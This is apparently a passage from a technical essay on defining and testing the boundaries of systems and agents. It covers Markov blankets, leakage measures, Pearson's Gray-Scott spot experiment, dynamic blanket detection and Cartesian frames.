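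In a large system with mostly local interactions, nearly all of these couplings and links are zero, so most terms vanish. Suppose, for example, that each external variable has three non-zero couplings and each internal variable has three non-zero links, scattered at random. The chance that no term has two non-zero factors is 29 per cent with ten variables to choose from, 91 per cent with a hundred, and 99 per cent with a thousand.

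The argument depends on the scattering. Heins and Da Costa themselves say that whether locality is a fair assumption depends on what real systems are like. Even if it is fair, variables close to a boundary are the most likely to have connections in common, and they matter most for whether that boundary leaks. Adding a million unrelated variables to the one-way chain would make a typical pair of variables independent, but it wouldn't change the leakage through b.

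Other defenders accept approximate blankets. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, describes "soft" blankets and an index that is zero for a perfect blanket and grows as a system gets closer to having everything coupled to everything else. Ramstead reports that Sakthivadivel has proved that this index tends to zero as systems get larger, and concludes that essentially all sufficiently large systems have blankets in this sense. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) similarly holds that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones.

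Da Costa (*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, 2023) is more cautious and still treats the step from path blankets to steady-state blankets in large nonlinear systems as a conjecture with only "partial demonstrations". The two positions may be compatible, since an approximate blanket in the limit of infinite size is a weaker claim than an exact blanket in a finite system. But a result about the limit doesn't establish how closely a particular cell's membrane approximates a blanket. The tests by Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues don't establish this either, because both of their systems had only six variables.

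### Using the whole history

A more direct response is to stop requiring a steady-state blanket. According to Da Costa, it has become clear that a thing's boundary should be defined by a blanket over trajectories. The one-way chain is then no longer a counterexample, because b's history does separate z from s. The claims about inference must also change to concern the most likely paths of the internal and active states, rather than the most likely states at an instant.

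Sakthivadivel measures how far a system falls short of a path blanket by the conditional mutual information between the inside's history and the outside's history, given the boundary's history:

G = I(outside history; inside history | boundary history).

G is zero exactly when the boundary is a path blanket. It also measures how much the real system differs from an imaginary one in which the inside and the outside each relate to the boundary as they do in the real system, but are otherwise unrelated to each other. Observing the two systems in less detail can't make them easier to tell apart, so if G is small, the imaginary system is a good substitute for the real one at any level of detail.

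A path blanket can still fail if the modeller leaves out a common cause or starts recording too late. The greenhouse's path blanket fails if sunlight warms both the outdoor air and the controller's casing and nobody records the sunlight. Sakthivadivel shows that an unrecorded common cause generally creates leakage, unless the boundary's history already accounts for its effect. If recording starts when the one-way chain is already in its steady state, z and s are dependent given b from the beginning. Part of that dependence remains however long the recording continues, although it affects the current values less and less.

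Friston's equations also permanently assign every variable to the inside, the boundary or the outside, whereas *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lets these assignments change over time.

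## Testing a proposed boundary on data

Measuring the dependence between whole histories takes a lot of data, because a history contains a separate variable for every moment. Measuring how much information gets past a boundary from one moment to the next requires less data.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. V is the inside, which Critch calls the viscera, and E is the environment. The boundary consists of an active part A, which the inside mainly controls, and a passive part P, which the environment mainly controls. A and P correspond to Friston's active and sensory states, respectively. The four parts describe the world completely, and its next state depends on the past only through its present state.

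Write V′ for the inside at the next moment, and likewise for the other parts. Then

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is how much the present environment adds to a prediction of the next inside and the next actions when the present inside and the whole boundary are already known. Exfiltration is how much the present inside adds to a prediction of the next perceptions and the next environment when the whole boundary and the present environment are already known. Critch combines the values for all time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum.

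The present inside has to be among the known variables because the inside and the environment may share a past. *Measuring Information Transfer* points out that time-lagged mutual information can't distinguish information two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or common inputs, and it proposes transfer entropy instead. For a system whose next state depends only on its present one, *Response and flux of information in extended non-equilibrium dynamics* (2021) gives the transfer entropy from Y to X as I(X′; Y | X), the information Y adds about X's next state when X's present state is already known. Infiltration has the same form, with the passive boundary as an additional known variable, so information that arrives through the sensors doesn't count as leakage.

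For example, in one version of the greenhouse, the weather is a new coin toss at every step. The reading copies the weather, the controller copies the reading and the heater copies the controller, each one step late and with probability 0.9. Infiltration is zero, because the next controller setting depends only on the reading and the next heater state depends only on the controller. If we add a frost guard, a switch on the outside wall that turns the heater on whenever it is cold, regardless of the controller's setting, infiltration rises to 0.41 bits and exfiltration stays at zero. Nearly all of the infiltration comes from the times when the controller is idle, because the weather affects the heater most then.

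Critch splits the boundary into A and P to describe the system as making decisions. A decision rule takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule doesn't take the environment as an input, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The split also determines what counts as leakage. If the left side of the formula included the whole boundary along with the inside, the weather's effect on the sensor would count as leakage, even though a sensor is meant to respond to the weather. If the formula left out the boundary's next state, the frost guard's effect wouldn't count, because the frost guard acts on the heater and not on the controller.

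Critch calls the resulting boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" and uses it to define a living system. Such a system is a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its inside from everything else. The boundary has active features that carry influence outward and passive features that carry it inward. Together, the boundary and the inside make decisions that maintain this structure. This last condition goes beyond a leakage test because it also concerns how the system's actions affect its future boundary.

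In a comment on the essay, Garrabrant objected that the split into active and passive is unrealistic, because some features of a boundary may be controlled by both sides and others by neither. Garrabrant would define the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the inside, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment, even if the two overlap. Critch replied that each feature could be assigned to the side that controls more of it, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing credit among contributors. Garrabrant accepted that this gives a definition but doubted that it gives natural categories. The disagreement matters in practice because moving a feature from the passive part to the active part can turn a perception into a leak.

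A boundary can leak at an instant without any infiltration. In the one-way chain of outdoor temperature, sensor and running average, the outdoor temperature and the running average remain slightly dependent given the sensor's current temperature, although no influence bypasses the sensor. The infiltration measured from a record also depends on its time step. Hourly records of the chain give 0.019 bits per step, because within an hour the outdoor temperature can affect the sensor and, through it, the running average. Six-minute records give only 0.00007 bits per step. For continuous time, *Response and flux of information in extended non-equilibrium dynamics* uses the information transferred per unit of time as the step shrinks towards zero. In the chain, this rate is zero.

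A program described in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) applies a one-step test to simulated data. It groups variables that share a lot of information, treats each group as a candidate agent, and checks whether the inside and outside at the next step are independent given the present inside and boundary. It tolerates a small amount of leftover dependence, and if the groups fail, it tries again with fewer of them. The program quickly merged agents that shared resources, because it counted their interactions as leftover dependence. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels in different places that responded to the sun in the same way. A group that passes the test may therefore not be what most people would call a single agent.

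### Self-replicating spots

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested a boundary that nobody had designed. The Gray-Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse across a flat surface. Under some conditions, the chemicals form spots that grow, stretch and divide, compete for the chemical they consume, and die. Pearson, who described the dividing spots in 1993, calls them organisms. Pearson knows of no earlier direct test of a Markov blanket in interacting, self-replicating structures spread over space.

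If u is the concentration of the substrate and v that of the activator, the equations are

∂u/∂t = Dᵤ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = Dᵥ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The ∇² terms describe diffusion, and the uv² term describes a reaction in which the activator turns substrate into more activator. Fresh substrate enters at a rate set by F, and the activator disappears at the rate F + k. Pearson used a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with F = 0.018 and k = 0.055, which make the spots divide and die chaotically. A typical spot had a radius of about 20 pixels.

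A program outlined the spots in four steps:

1. It chose a cutoff for v in each frame and treated everything above it as spot.
2. It marked the local peaks of v, at least 24 pixels apart, as the centres of spots.
3. It turned v upside down, so that each spot became a bowl, filled all the bowls at the same rate, and drew a boundary wherever the water from two bowls met.
4. It joined touching regions that overlapped too much to be separate spots.

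Pearson then reduced each spot to four numbers. The interior variable is the average of v in the spot's core, at least half a radius from the edge. The exterior variable is the average of v in a ring 24 pixels wide just outside the edge. The boundary variables are the two fluxes, the net rates at which u and v diffuse across the edge.

Averaging discards a lot of information, but it can't create a false dependence between interior and exterior, because replacing each side with a summary can only lower their conditional mutual information or leave it unchanged. A positive result for the averages is therefore a lower bound for the full interior and exterior. This argument assumes that the outlines don't depend on the values inside them, which Pearson calls reasonable but unverified. It also doesn't justify the choice of boundary variables, since a fuller description of the same edge might screen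 off the interior from the exterior better than two fluxes do.

Friston's account also sets conditions on timing and direction. The spots moved slowly, by a median of 3 per cent of their radius in the time the chemical background takes to relax. The fluxes changed more slowly than the interior but not more slowly than the exterior, so it's unclear whether the boundary is slow enough in Friston's sense. In all of the roughly 96,000 observations, substrate flowed in and activator flowed out. Pearson gives this little weight, because a spot is by definition a region high in activator and low in substrate, so diffusion almost guarantees those directions.

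### What the flux screens

Each spot in each frame counted as one observation. Pearson collected observations from a long simulation and from three sets of shorter simulations, which started from the same settled pattern with small random changes. The linear test compares the ordinary correlation between interior and exterior with their partial correlation given the flux. Because the two fluxes are almost perfectly correlated, Pearson combined them into one variable for this test.

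| Simulations | Observations | Correlation | Partial correlation given flux | Shared variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short runs | 566,689 | −0.233 | −0.182 | 39.1% |
| 1,000 short runs | 566,012 | −0.235 | −0.184 | 38.3% |
| 500 longer runs | 288,286 | −0.244 | −0.189 | 40.2% |
| one long run | 96,315 | −0.240 | −0.190 | 37.7% |

Controlling for the flux removes about 38 to 40 per cent of the variance that interior and exterior share, whereas controlling for a Markov blanket should remove all of it. Spots in the same frame influence each other and aren't independent observations, so Pearson also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole frames or whole runs. The resulting uncertainty intervals were somewhat wider but still far from zero.

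A linear test can miss other kinds of dependence, but no test can detect every kind. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved this for continuous conditioning variables. If a test gives a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it also detects any real dependence at most 5 per cent of the time. Intuitively, no two observations have the same value of a continuous variable, so one never observes how two other quantities vary while that variable stays fixed. If the variable has only two values, one can test for independence at each of them. If it is continuous, the analyst must assume something about the data, for example that observations with similar fluxes are comparable.

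The method of Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, relies on an assumption of this kind. For each observation, a program finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, comparing interior, exterior and boundary together. It then counts the observations within that distance when it compares only the boundary (n_B), only the boundary and the interior (n_IB), or only the boundary and the exterior (n_EB). The estimate is

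ψ(k) + average of [ψ(n_B) − ψ(n_IB) − ψ(n_EB)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large counts. If interior and exterior are independent given the boundary, k × n_B is roughly equal to n_IB × n_EB, and the estimate is close to zero.

No formula gives the chance variation of this estimate, so Runge simulates it by repeatedly exchanging interior values among observations with similar boundary values. This breaks any remaining link between interior and exterior but keeps the link each has with the boundary. Exchanging interior values across the whole sample would also break their link with the boundary, and in Runge's simulations this made false alarms more common. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) derives conditions under which local exchanges control the rate of false alarms for distributions that are smooth enough.

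Pearson used the same kind of estimate on random subsamples of 8,000 observations, with 300 local exchanges for each, and checked the method on 48 artificial data sets in which the flux really did screen. About 6 per cent of them crossed a threshold that 5 per cent should cross. For the spots, the results were as follows, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Known variables | Dependence between interior and exterior | Change |
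|---|---|---|
| none | 0.075 | |
| flux of u and v | 0.130 | up 73% |
| concentrations of u and v at the boundary | 0.061 | down 19% |

Knowing the flux makes interior and exterior more dependent. The dependence increased in all 20 subsamples, and the estimates were at least 21 standard deviations above those from the local exchanges. The linear test did not detect this increase because it measures only a small part of the dependence. Two normally distributed variables with a correlation of −0.24 would share 0.030 nats, less than half of the 0.075 that Pearson found before conditioning.

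Pearson's explanation is that the flux is a collider, since it depends on the concentrations on both sides of the edge. The same thing happens when heat flows through a greenhouse wall in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Suppose the two temperatures vary independently, each with a standard deviation of five degrees, and someone can infer their difference from the heat flow with a typical error of one degree. The temperatures then have a correlation of 0.96 given the heat flow.

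Conditioning on the boundary concentrations lowers the dependence, whereas conditioning on the flux raises it. This supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it. Chemicals reach the edge from both sides, so the concentration there is also a joint effect of the two sides, though it reflects their recent past rather than their present difference. In the row of rooms that exchange heat, the middle room screens off the rooms on either side perfectly even though it receives heat from both, but that system is at equilibrium. The Gray-Scott reaction runs in only one direction, so perfect screening isn't guaranteed for the spots.

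Several mundane explanations for the leftover correlation failed. Controlling for the number of neighbours made it slightly stronger, at −0.226, and subtracting each frame's average changed it by about 4 per cent. When Pearson compared each spot only with its own lifetime average, the correlation was −0.261, so it doesn't come from mixing different kinds of spots. It was −0.097 in the youngest third of spots and about four times as strong in the older ones.

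How the spots were outlined had a larger effect on the linear result. With a fixed cutoff for v and a separate step for splitting touching spots, the partial correlation shrank to −0.068, about a third of its earlier size. The nonlinear result was more stable, and knowing the flux still raised the dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The evidence that the flux fails to screen is therefore much firmer than the estimate of how strong the linear leakage is.

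### Thin and thick boundaries

Conditioning on variables from the surrounding field can lower the dependence between interior and exterior without showing that the boundary separates them. When Pearson conditioned on the flux and on the average of u in seven rings around the spot, the dependence fell from 0.134 to 0.001 nats. But these rings lay inside the region that defined the exterior variable, and together they explained 86 to 92 per cent of its variance. Conditioning on a noisy copy of the exterior variable lowered the dependence nearly as much. If the exterior is already known, the interior can't add any information about it, so this result is little evidence about the boundary.

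Pearson therefore ran a test in which the boundary and the exterior couldn't overlap. The boundary was the flux together with a band of the surrounding field, which Pearson described by three averages of each chemical. The exterior was a ring 24 pixels wide beyond the band. Pearson fixed these choices in advance, and repeated the test on placebo disks, regions of the same size as the spots but in places where there was no spot. The dependence, again in nats, was:

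| Width of band in pixels | Disks without a spot | Spots |
|---|---|---|
| no band, flux alone | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| 40 | −0.006 | 0.004 |
| 64 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| 96 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Negative values are estimation noise. The value for the flux alone is higher than before because the exterior ring differs slightly from the earlier one. Once the band is at least 24 pixels wide, roughly the radius of a spot, the dependence between the interior and the field beyond the band is at most 0.005 nats. Distance may explain part of this drop, since a wider band pushes the exterior ring further out and most of the coupling lies within about one radius of the edge.

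The placebo disks show that a thick band screens because of how the chemicals spread, not because there is an organism inside it. Disks without a spot need a band of only 16 pixels, 8 fewer than the spots need, so a spot is, if anything, harder to screen than an empty patch. Only this 8-pixel difference is specific to the spots, and the evidence for it is weaker because Pearson used one subsample for the disks and three for the spots.

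Both sides of the dispute over the free energy principle can accept this outcome. The thin boundaries fail, as Aguilera and colleagues would expect for boundaries without the right pattern of couplings. The thick boundary succeeds to a good approximation, which fits the defenders' view that systems with local interactions have approximate blankets. But if a patch of empty field also has a blanket, then having one is weak evidence that something is an organism, and even weaker evidence that it has beliefs about its surroundings.

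Pearson illustrates the last point by calculating a free energy for the spots, using a statistical model of how the exterior relates to the flux. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as the theory might suggest. But a simple measure of how far a spot's profile was from the average followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.934. Neither curve is evidence that the spots infer anything, since Pearson could have calculated both for a system that infers nothing.

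### What the spot experiment leaves open

Pearson tested two thin boundaries and a few thicker ones, at one setting of one model, and doesn't claim that the spots have no blanket. The equations are deterministic, whereas Friston's theory assumes random fluctuations and a steady state. Pearson's runs suggest that the statistics are stable over time, but don't prove that they match the long-run distribution. The outlines also depend on the chemical concentrations, and that alone could create some dependence.

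The experiment also tests only a single instant. Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, for example, defines blankets over paths rather than steady-state distributions, so Pearson's result doesn't count against them. The Gray-Scott equations give some reason to expect a path blanket, because each point responds directly only to its immediate surroundings. If a region stays in place, its starting state and the full history of both concentrations along its edge determine everything that happens inside. The history of the edge may therefore screen the inside from the outside well, even though the edge's present concentrations don't. But a spot's edge passes through different pixels as the spot moves, grows and divides.

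### A procedure for testing a boundary

Pearson's experiment suggests that an analyst testing another proposed boundary should choose the inside, the outside and the boundary before looking at the results, and check that the boundary variables don't already contain the outside. Pearson kept the flux as the main candidate even after the boundary concentrations had done better, because if he had switched to whichever variable looked best, critics could object that one can fit a blanket to anything.

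Next, the analyst needs to know what the estimate would be if the boundary did screen. Zero is a poor standard, because the estimate depends on the number of variables and their content. When Pearson added seven columns of random numbers to the flux, the estimated dependence fell from 0.134 to 0.046 nats, although random numbers can't screen anything. Averin and colleagues also warn that nearest-neighbour tests need large samples and become less reliable with more conditioning variables. Comparing the estimate with results from locally shuffled data, using the same variables and sample size, corrects for much of this problem. Running the whole procedure on artificial data with a known answer is also a useful check.

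Testing a placebo region then shows whether the result has anything to do with the system. For the spots, this was a disk of the same size in an empty part of the field. In a greenhouse with hundreds of sensors and switches, it could be a random group of variables with as many inside and boundary variables as the proposed agent. If most random groups pass, many groups that aren't agents will pass too.

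Finally, the analyst should report how much dependence remains, not only whether it is statistically significant. With 96,315 independent observations, a correlation of 0.01 would be about three standard errors from zero but would correspond to only 0.01 per cent of shared variance. A small number of nats can also make the dependence look weaker than it is. The 0.005 nats that remain outside Pearson's thick band equal the mutual information between two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.10. Whether that is small enough depends on what the boundary will be used for, so it helps to set the tolerance in advance too.

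## Boundaries that move or exchange matter

A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables. If each variable describes a fixed place, as each pixel did in Pearson's simulations, a blanket can't easily follow something that moves. Sorting particles instead of places doesn't solve the problem, because living things constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. To get around this, we can either define the boundary by variables that travel with the system or let each part of the world change sides over time.

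### An agent whose path depends on what it meets

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Abram Demski, 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that blankets can't mark out most agents. Suppose a causal graph has a node for each small region of space at each moment. An agent that stands still, or follows a path known in advance, occupies a fixed set of nodes, so one can draw a blanket around it. But most agents respond to what they meet, so which nodes they occupy depends on the values of other nodes.

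For example, suppose the greenhouse has a heater on wheels. A coin toss decides which end's lamp turns on, and the heater drives to that end. A set of nodes that includes both ends at the next moment contains the heater but also some empty air. A set that includes neither end misses the heater, and a set that includes only one end misses it half the time. Watching the lamps doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, not of one outcome.

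Blankets still exist in such a graph, since the graph rule gives one for any set of nodes. Eisenstat argues that no fixed set contains the agent and only the agent. One could start instead from a graph with a node for the heater itself, wherever it is. Demski objected that whoever draws this graph has already identified the agent and no longer needs a blanket to find it.

### Variables that travel with the agent

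John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. The definition requires only conditional independence, so a blanket can consist of any random variables, including functions of the whole state of the world. One example is the temperature of an agent's skin, which remains the same variable when the agent moves, although its value depends on where the skin is.

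The heater on wheels shows the difference this makes. Suppose each end of the greenhouse is cold or warm with equal probability, independently of the other end and of the lamps. The heater's controller responds correctly to the air around it with probability 0.9. The uncertainty about the controller's setting is then:

| What someone knows | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1 bit |
| temperature at the left end | 0.881 bits |
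| temperatures at both ends | 0.734 bits |
| temperature of the air around the heater | 0.469 bits |
| all of these, and the heater's position | 0.469 bits |

Someone who knows the temperatures at both ends can still learn 0.27 bits from the heater's position. But someone who knows the temperature around the heater has nothing more to learn, even without knowing where the heater is.

Demski accepted the reply and marked the essay as no longer endorsed, because it had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal graph. Wentworth then defended part of the original argument, suggesting that one presumably has to know where the agent is before one can say which function of the world's state is the blanket. Demski disagreed, arguing that one can know that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski is right about the definition, but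 an analyst who has only raw physical measurements must still locate the skin to calculate its temperature.

According to Demski, Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" with Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions, mainly about causation. Critch's account of boundaries, Demski's main target, has to distinguish inward from outward influence, but defining a variable as a function of the whole state doesn't specify the direction of influence.

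Suppose the heater is at the cold left end and the right end is warm. Someone could make the air around the heater warm by warming the left end or by pushing the heater to the right. The controller would respond the same way to both, but only warming the left end would help the seedlings there. The temperature around the heater therefore has a definite effect on the controller, but its effect on the seedlings depends on how the air became warm.

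One proposal in the discussion was to build a higher-level causal model and require its predictions about interventions to match those of the physical model. Every physical way of making a given higher-level change must then have the same higher-level effects. A model of just the controller and the air around it could meet this condition, but a model that also included the seedlings would need the heater's position as another variable.

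### Labels that change over time

In a comment on the same essay, the neuroscientist Jeff Beck pointed out that blankets don't have to be static, and added that having a blanket can't be what makes something an object, because every node has one. The nodes shared by several blankets don't always form a blanket, contrary to another of Beck's claims, and the greenhouse with two identical sensors is a counterexample.

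Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* presents an algorithm for finding moving boundaries in data. Beck and Ramstead argue that requiring a fixed boundary is too strict because it excludes flames, which move through their fuel and which critics of the free energy principle had used as a counterexample. They argue that the requirement is also too lenient because it counts any segment of a fuse as an object, whether or not the segment is burning. Allowing boundaries to move enormously increases the number of possible boundaries, so they look for the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

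The data are measurements of many small elements, such as balls, particles or points along a fuse. The algorithm explains them with a few large-scale variables: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the inside. Each of these can consist of several numbers, and they change from one time step to the next as follows:

s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise

z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise

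The A's are matrices that the algorithm estimates from the data. As in Friston's equations, the environment and the inside do not directly influence each other.

At each moment, every element also has the label "environment", "boundary" or "internal". The label determines which large-scale variables drive the element's measurements. For example, if a point on a fuse is labelled "boundary", its temperature is a linear function of b plus noise. Labels can change over time, but never directly between "environment" and "internal", so an element can enter or leave an object only through the object's boundary.

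Each label can have several roles, each with its own linear function, because a single function per label would be too crude. For example, burnt and unburnt fuse both belong to a flame's environment but have very different properties. According to the notes to the program, *pyDMBD*, using a few roles per label gives more sensible results and is especially important for travelling waves.

In the simulated fuse, 200 points at 800 moments make 160,000 labels for each flame, so trying every combination is impossible. The algorithm uses variational Bayesian expectation maximisation instead. It approximates the probabilities of the unknowns by treating the large-scale variables, the labels and the model's parameters as independent of one another, and improves the estimate of each in turn:

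1. Using its current estimates of s, b and z, it calculates how probable each label is for each element at each moment.
2. Using these probabilities, it re-estimates how s, b and z change over time.
3. It re-estimates the parameters, which include the A matrices, the functions for each role and the probabilities of label changes.
4. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

The algorithm tries to maximise a score called the evidence lower bound:

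score = log P(data) − D,

where P(data) is the probability of the data under the model, and D measures how far the approximation is from the exact probabilities of the unknowns. D is never negative, so the score can't exceed log P(data). The preference for simple dynamics comes from P(data), which is an average over all the parameter values that the model allows. A model with more freedom than it needs spreads its probability over many data sets that didn't occur, and this lowers the score. For the fuse, the model had twelve large-scale variables available, but the dynamics it found were roughly six-dimensional.

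Beck and Ramstead state that the missing links between s and z make them independent given the history of b. This is not true of the model as written. Its second equation allows a single boundary variable to depend on both s and z, which makes that variable a collider, like the middle room in the row of three. The algorithm guarantees a path blanket only if each boundary variable depends on just one of the two, and it doesn't impose that condition.

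### Four simulated systems

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulations. Because it can settle on a solution that isn't the best, they ran it at least ten times for each and showed the run with the highest score. These are the labels it found in the first three:

| Simulation | Internal | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | moving balls | balls at the moment of impact | balls nearly at rest |
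| Newton's cradle, second most common result | balls swinging on one side | balls nearly at rest | balls swinging on the other side |
| burning fuse | burning zone | front and back of the burning zone | burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz system | states near one lobe | crossings between the lobes | states near the other lobe |

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls that just touch. When a ball at one end swings in, it stops on impact and the ball at the other end swings out. Beck and Ramstead displaced between zero and three balls at the start and varied the angles slightly at random. An older algorithm, which relies on the forces between the balls and gives each ball a permanent label, found an object centred on the middle ball regardless of how the balls moved. The new algorithm gave the same label to balls that moved together.

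In the most common result, the object is a motion that passes from ball to ball. For most of each swing, no ball has the boundary label, although the model still has boundary variables. Beck and Ramstead count both results as successes, because people tend to see the cradle either as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. But the resting balls are the environment in one result and the boundary in the other, so the data and the algorithm don't determine a single division.

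The fuse is a better test of a moving boundary, because its parts stay in place while the flame travels along it. In the simulation, heat spreads along a row of fuel particles, which ignite at a critical temperature. Beck and Ramstead varied the supply of fuel and oxygen, so that some flames moved steadily, some sped up and slowed down, and some went out. The algorithm received the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at every point for 200 flames. As a flame passes a point on the fuse, the point's label changes from environment to boundary to internal and back. In the example they show, the internal and boundary labels disappear at about the time the flame goes out.

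The large-scale variables were less intuitive than the labels. The internal variable followed the release of heat, while the position of the flame was easiest to read from the environment's variable. Some runs produced a different division, with the burnt fuse as the object and the zone of heat release as its boundary. These runs scored lower on the algorithm's own criterion than the runs that produced the more intuitive division.

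For the Lorenz system, Beck and Ramstead used a single copy and treated its three coordinates as one element. The state circles one of two lobes and switches between them at irregular times. As the table shows, the boundary label appears during the crossings, but the algorithm's rules make this almost inevitable. A label can't change directly from internal to environment, so any run that uses both must also use the boundary label. With only one element, nothing is outside the object while the object is present. The labels divide the system's history into phases, and Beck and Ramstead suggest reading the result as a phase transition in which a single object changes identity.

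The fourth simulation, Particle Lenia, produces something like a cell. Its particles attract or repel one another depending on how far apart they are, and a random soup of them soon forms a nucleus and a membrane. Later the membrane grows rotating structures that resemble flagella, and the nucleus tightens. The model allowed up to eleven objects, each with its own inside and boundary, and used five: the soup, the simple membrane, the later membrane, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus.

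The algorithm separated the nucleus from the membrane without being told that either existed. But it gave the membrane a new label when its shape changed, although most people would call it the same membrane. The algorithm groups elements by how they behave, which helps to identify kinds of objects but doesn't by itself track one object through a change. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept changing labels as the nucleus pulsed. They moved between parts of the cell, so this doesn't test a cell that takes in matter from outside.

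### How much the tests establish

Beck and Ramstead judged success by the score and by whether the labels agreed with human intuition. They didn't measure how often the labels matched a boundary known in advance, and all the data came from simulations. The score also can't show that a system has a boundary, because every solution being compared has one built in. A fairer test would fit the same model with direct links between s and z allowed, and check whether the score improved. Beck and Ramstead reported no such comparison and no measurement of leakage like Pearson's.

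They also warn that the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction", for two reasons. Its equations are linear, so it treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise. Also, in the general model, the chance that a label changes depends on the boundary variables, but the version they tested drops this dependence to make the calculation easier. Without new data, the label probabilities then quickly become uniform, and the model can no longer locate the object. The tests therefore concern labelling a complete recording, not forecasting where a boundary will go next.

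*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adapts the algorithm to product design by adding a penalty for boundaries that don't meet a designer's requirements. The simulated cups consisted of 30 points with measurements such as temperature and wall thickness. When all 30 points gave almost the same signal, the requirements for an espresso cup produced a boundary of six points in all five runs, and those for a travel mug produced one of three points. In another simulation, Possati raised the target temperature for the outside of a cup from 25 to 80 °C. The boundary had two points at every target below 80 °C and eleven at 80 °C.

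Possati describes these simulations as an illustration of the theory, not as empirical validation. They add no evidence about moving boundaries, because the program labelled each point by its average over time. They do show that the same data can give different boundaries under different scoring criteria.

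## Writing a situation as a Cartesian frame

A Markov blanket describes how a system and its surroundings actually behave, but not what else the system could have done. We need to know those alternatives to describe the system as making a choice, and a Cartesian frame starts from a list of them.

### Options, environment states and worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues define a Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W as a triple

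C = (A, E, ·),

where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of environment states, and · is a function from A × E to W. If the agent takes option a and the environment is in state e, the resulting world is a · e. When A and E are finite, one can write the frame as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment state and a world in each cell. The worlds can be detailed histories, short descriptions or even numbers that measure how much the agent likes each outcome.

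The image of a frame is the set of worlds that appear in its matrix. Different cells may contain the same world. The factorisation S = A × E introduced earlier is the special case in which every world appears in exactly one cell.

Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces, named after Po-Hsiang Chu, who worked out the construction in a master's thesis in the late 1970s. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* explains that only the interpretation is new. Chu spaces are closely related to linear logic, whose operations resemble the ways of combining frames.

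Swapping the rows and columns of a frame gives another frame, in which the old environment states are the options. The definition is therefore symmetric between agent and environment. In the greenhouse example, the weather could be the "agent", with two options, cold and warm. Any reason for calling the controller an agent and the weather its environment has to come from outside the matrix, such as the fact that the controller has a goal.

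### From the greenhouse's blanket to its frame

The controller's blanket in the greenhouse consists of the sensor reading and the heater. To build a frame for the controller, we can take the reading as its input and the heater as its output, and let its options be all the rules that assign a heater setting to each reading. With two readings and two settings, there are four such rules. Suppose for now that the sensor is never wrong and the heater always obeys. The environment then has just two states, and a world is a pair of weather and heater setting:

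| Rule | Cold weather | Warm weather |
|---|---|---|
| always on | cold, on | warm, on |
| always off | cold, off | warm, off |
| on if the reading is "cold" | cold, on | warm, off |
| on if the reading is "warm" | cold, off | warm, on |

All four worlds appear in the matrix, so the image is the whole of W.

The blanket identifies the variables through which the controller and the weather interact, but it doesn't determine which options belong in the frame. In the probability model, the controller followed a single rule, with occasional errors, of heating when the reading was "cold". However long we recorded that greenhouse, we couldn't learn from the record whether the other three rules were also options. We include them because someone could have programmed the controller differently. A modeller who regards the program as fixed would write a frame with only one row. We can't use the theory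 to choose between these frames, because it starts by assuming that the agent can choose freely from a given set of options.

### Ensurable, controllable and observable sets

A set of worlds represents a fact about the world. For example, the fact that the greenhouse is comfortable corresponds to the set containing "cold, on" and "warm, off". Garrabrant uses the matrix to define what an agent can do about such a fact. For a set S of worlds:

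- S is ensurable if some option a gives a · e ∈ S for every environment state e.
- S is preventable if some option a gives a · e ∉ S for every environment state e.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

An agent can ensure S if one whole row lies inside S, and can prevent S if one whole row lies outside it. In the greenhouse, the third rule ensures comfort and the fourth prevents it, so comfort is controllable. The first two rules make whether the heater is on controllable too. The agent can't even ensure cold weather, since every row contains a warm world.

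The definition of "observable" is less obvious. S is observable in the frame if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, there is an option a such that, for every environment state e,

a · e = a₀ · e if a · e ∈ S, and a · e = a₁ · e if a · e ∉ S.

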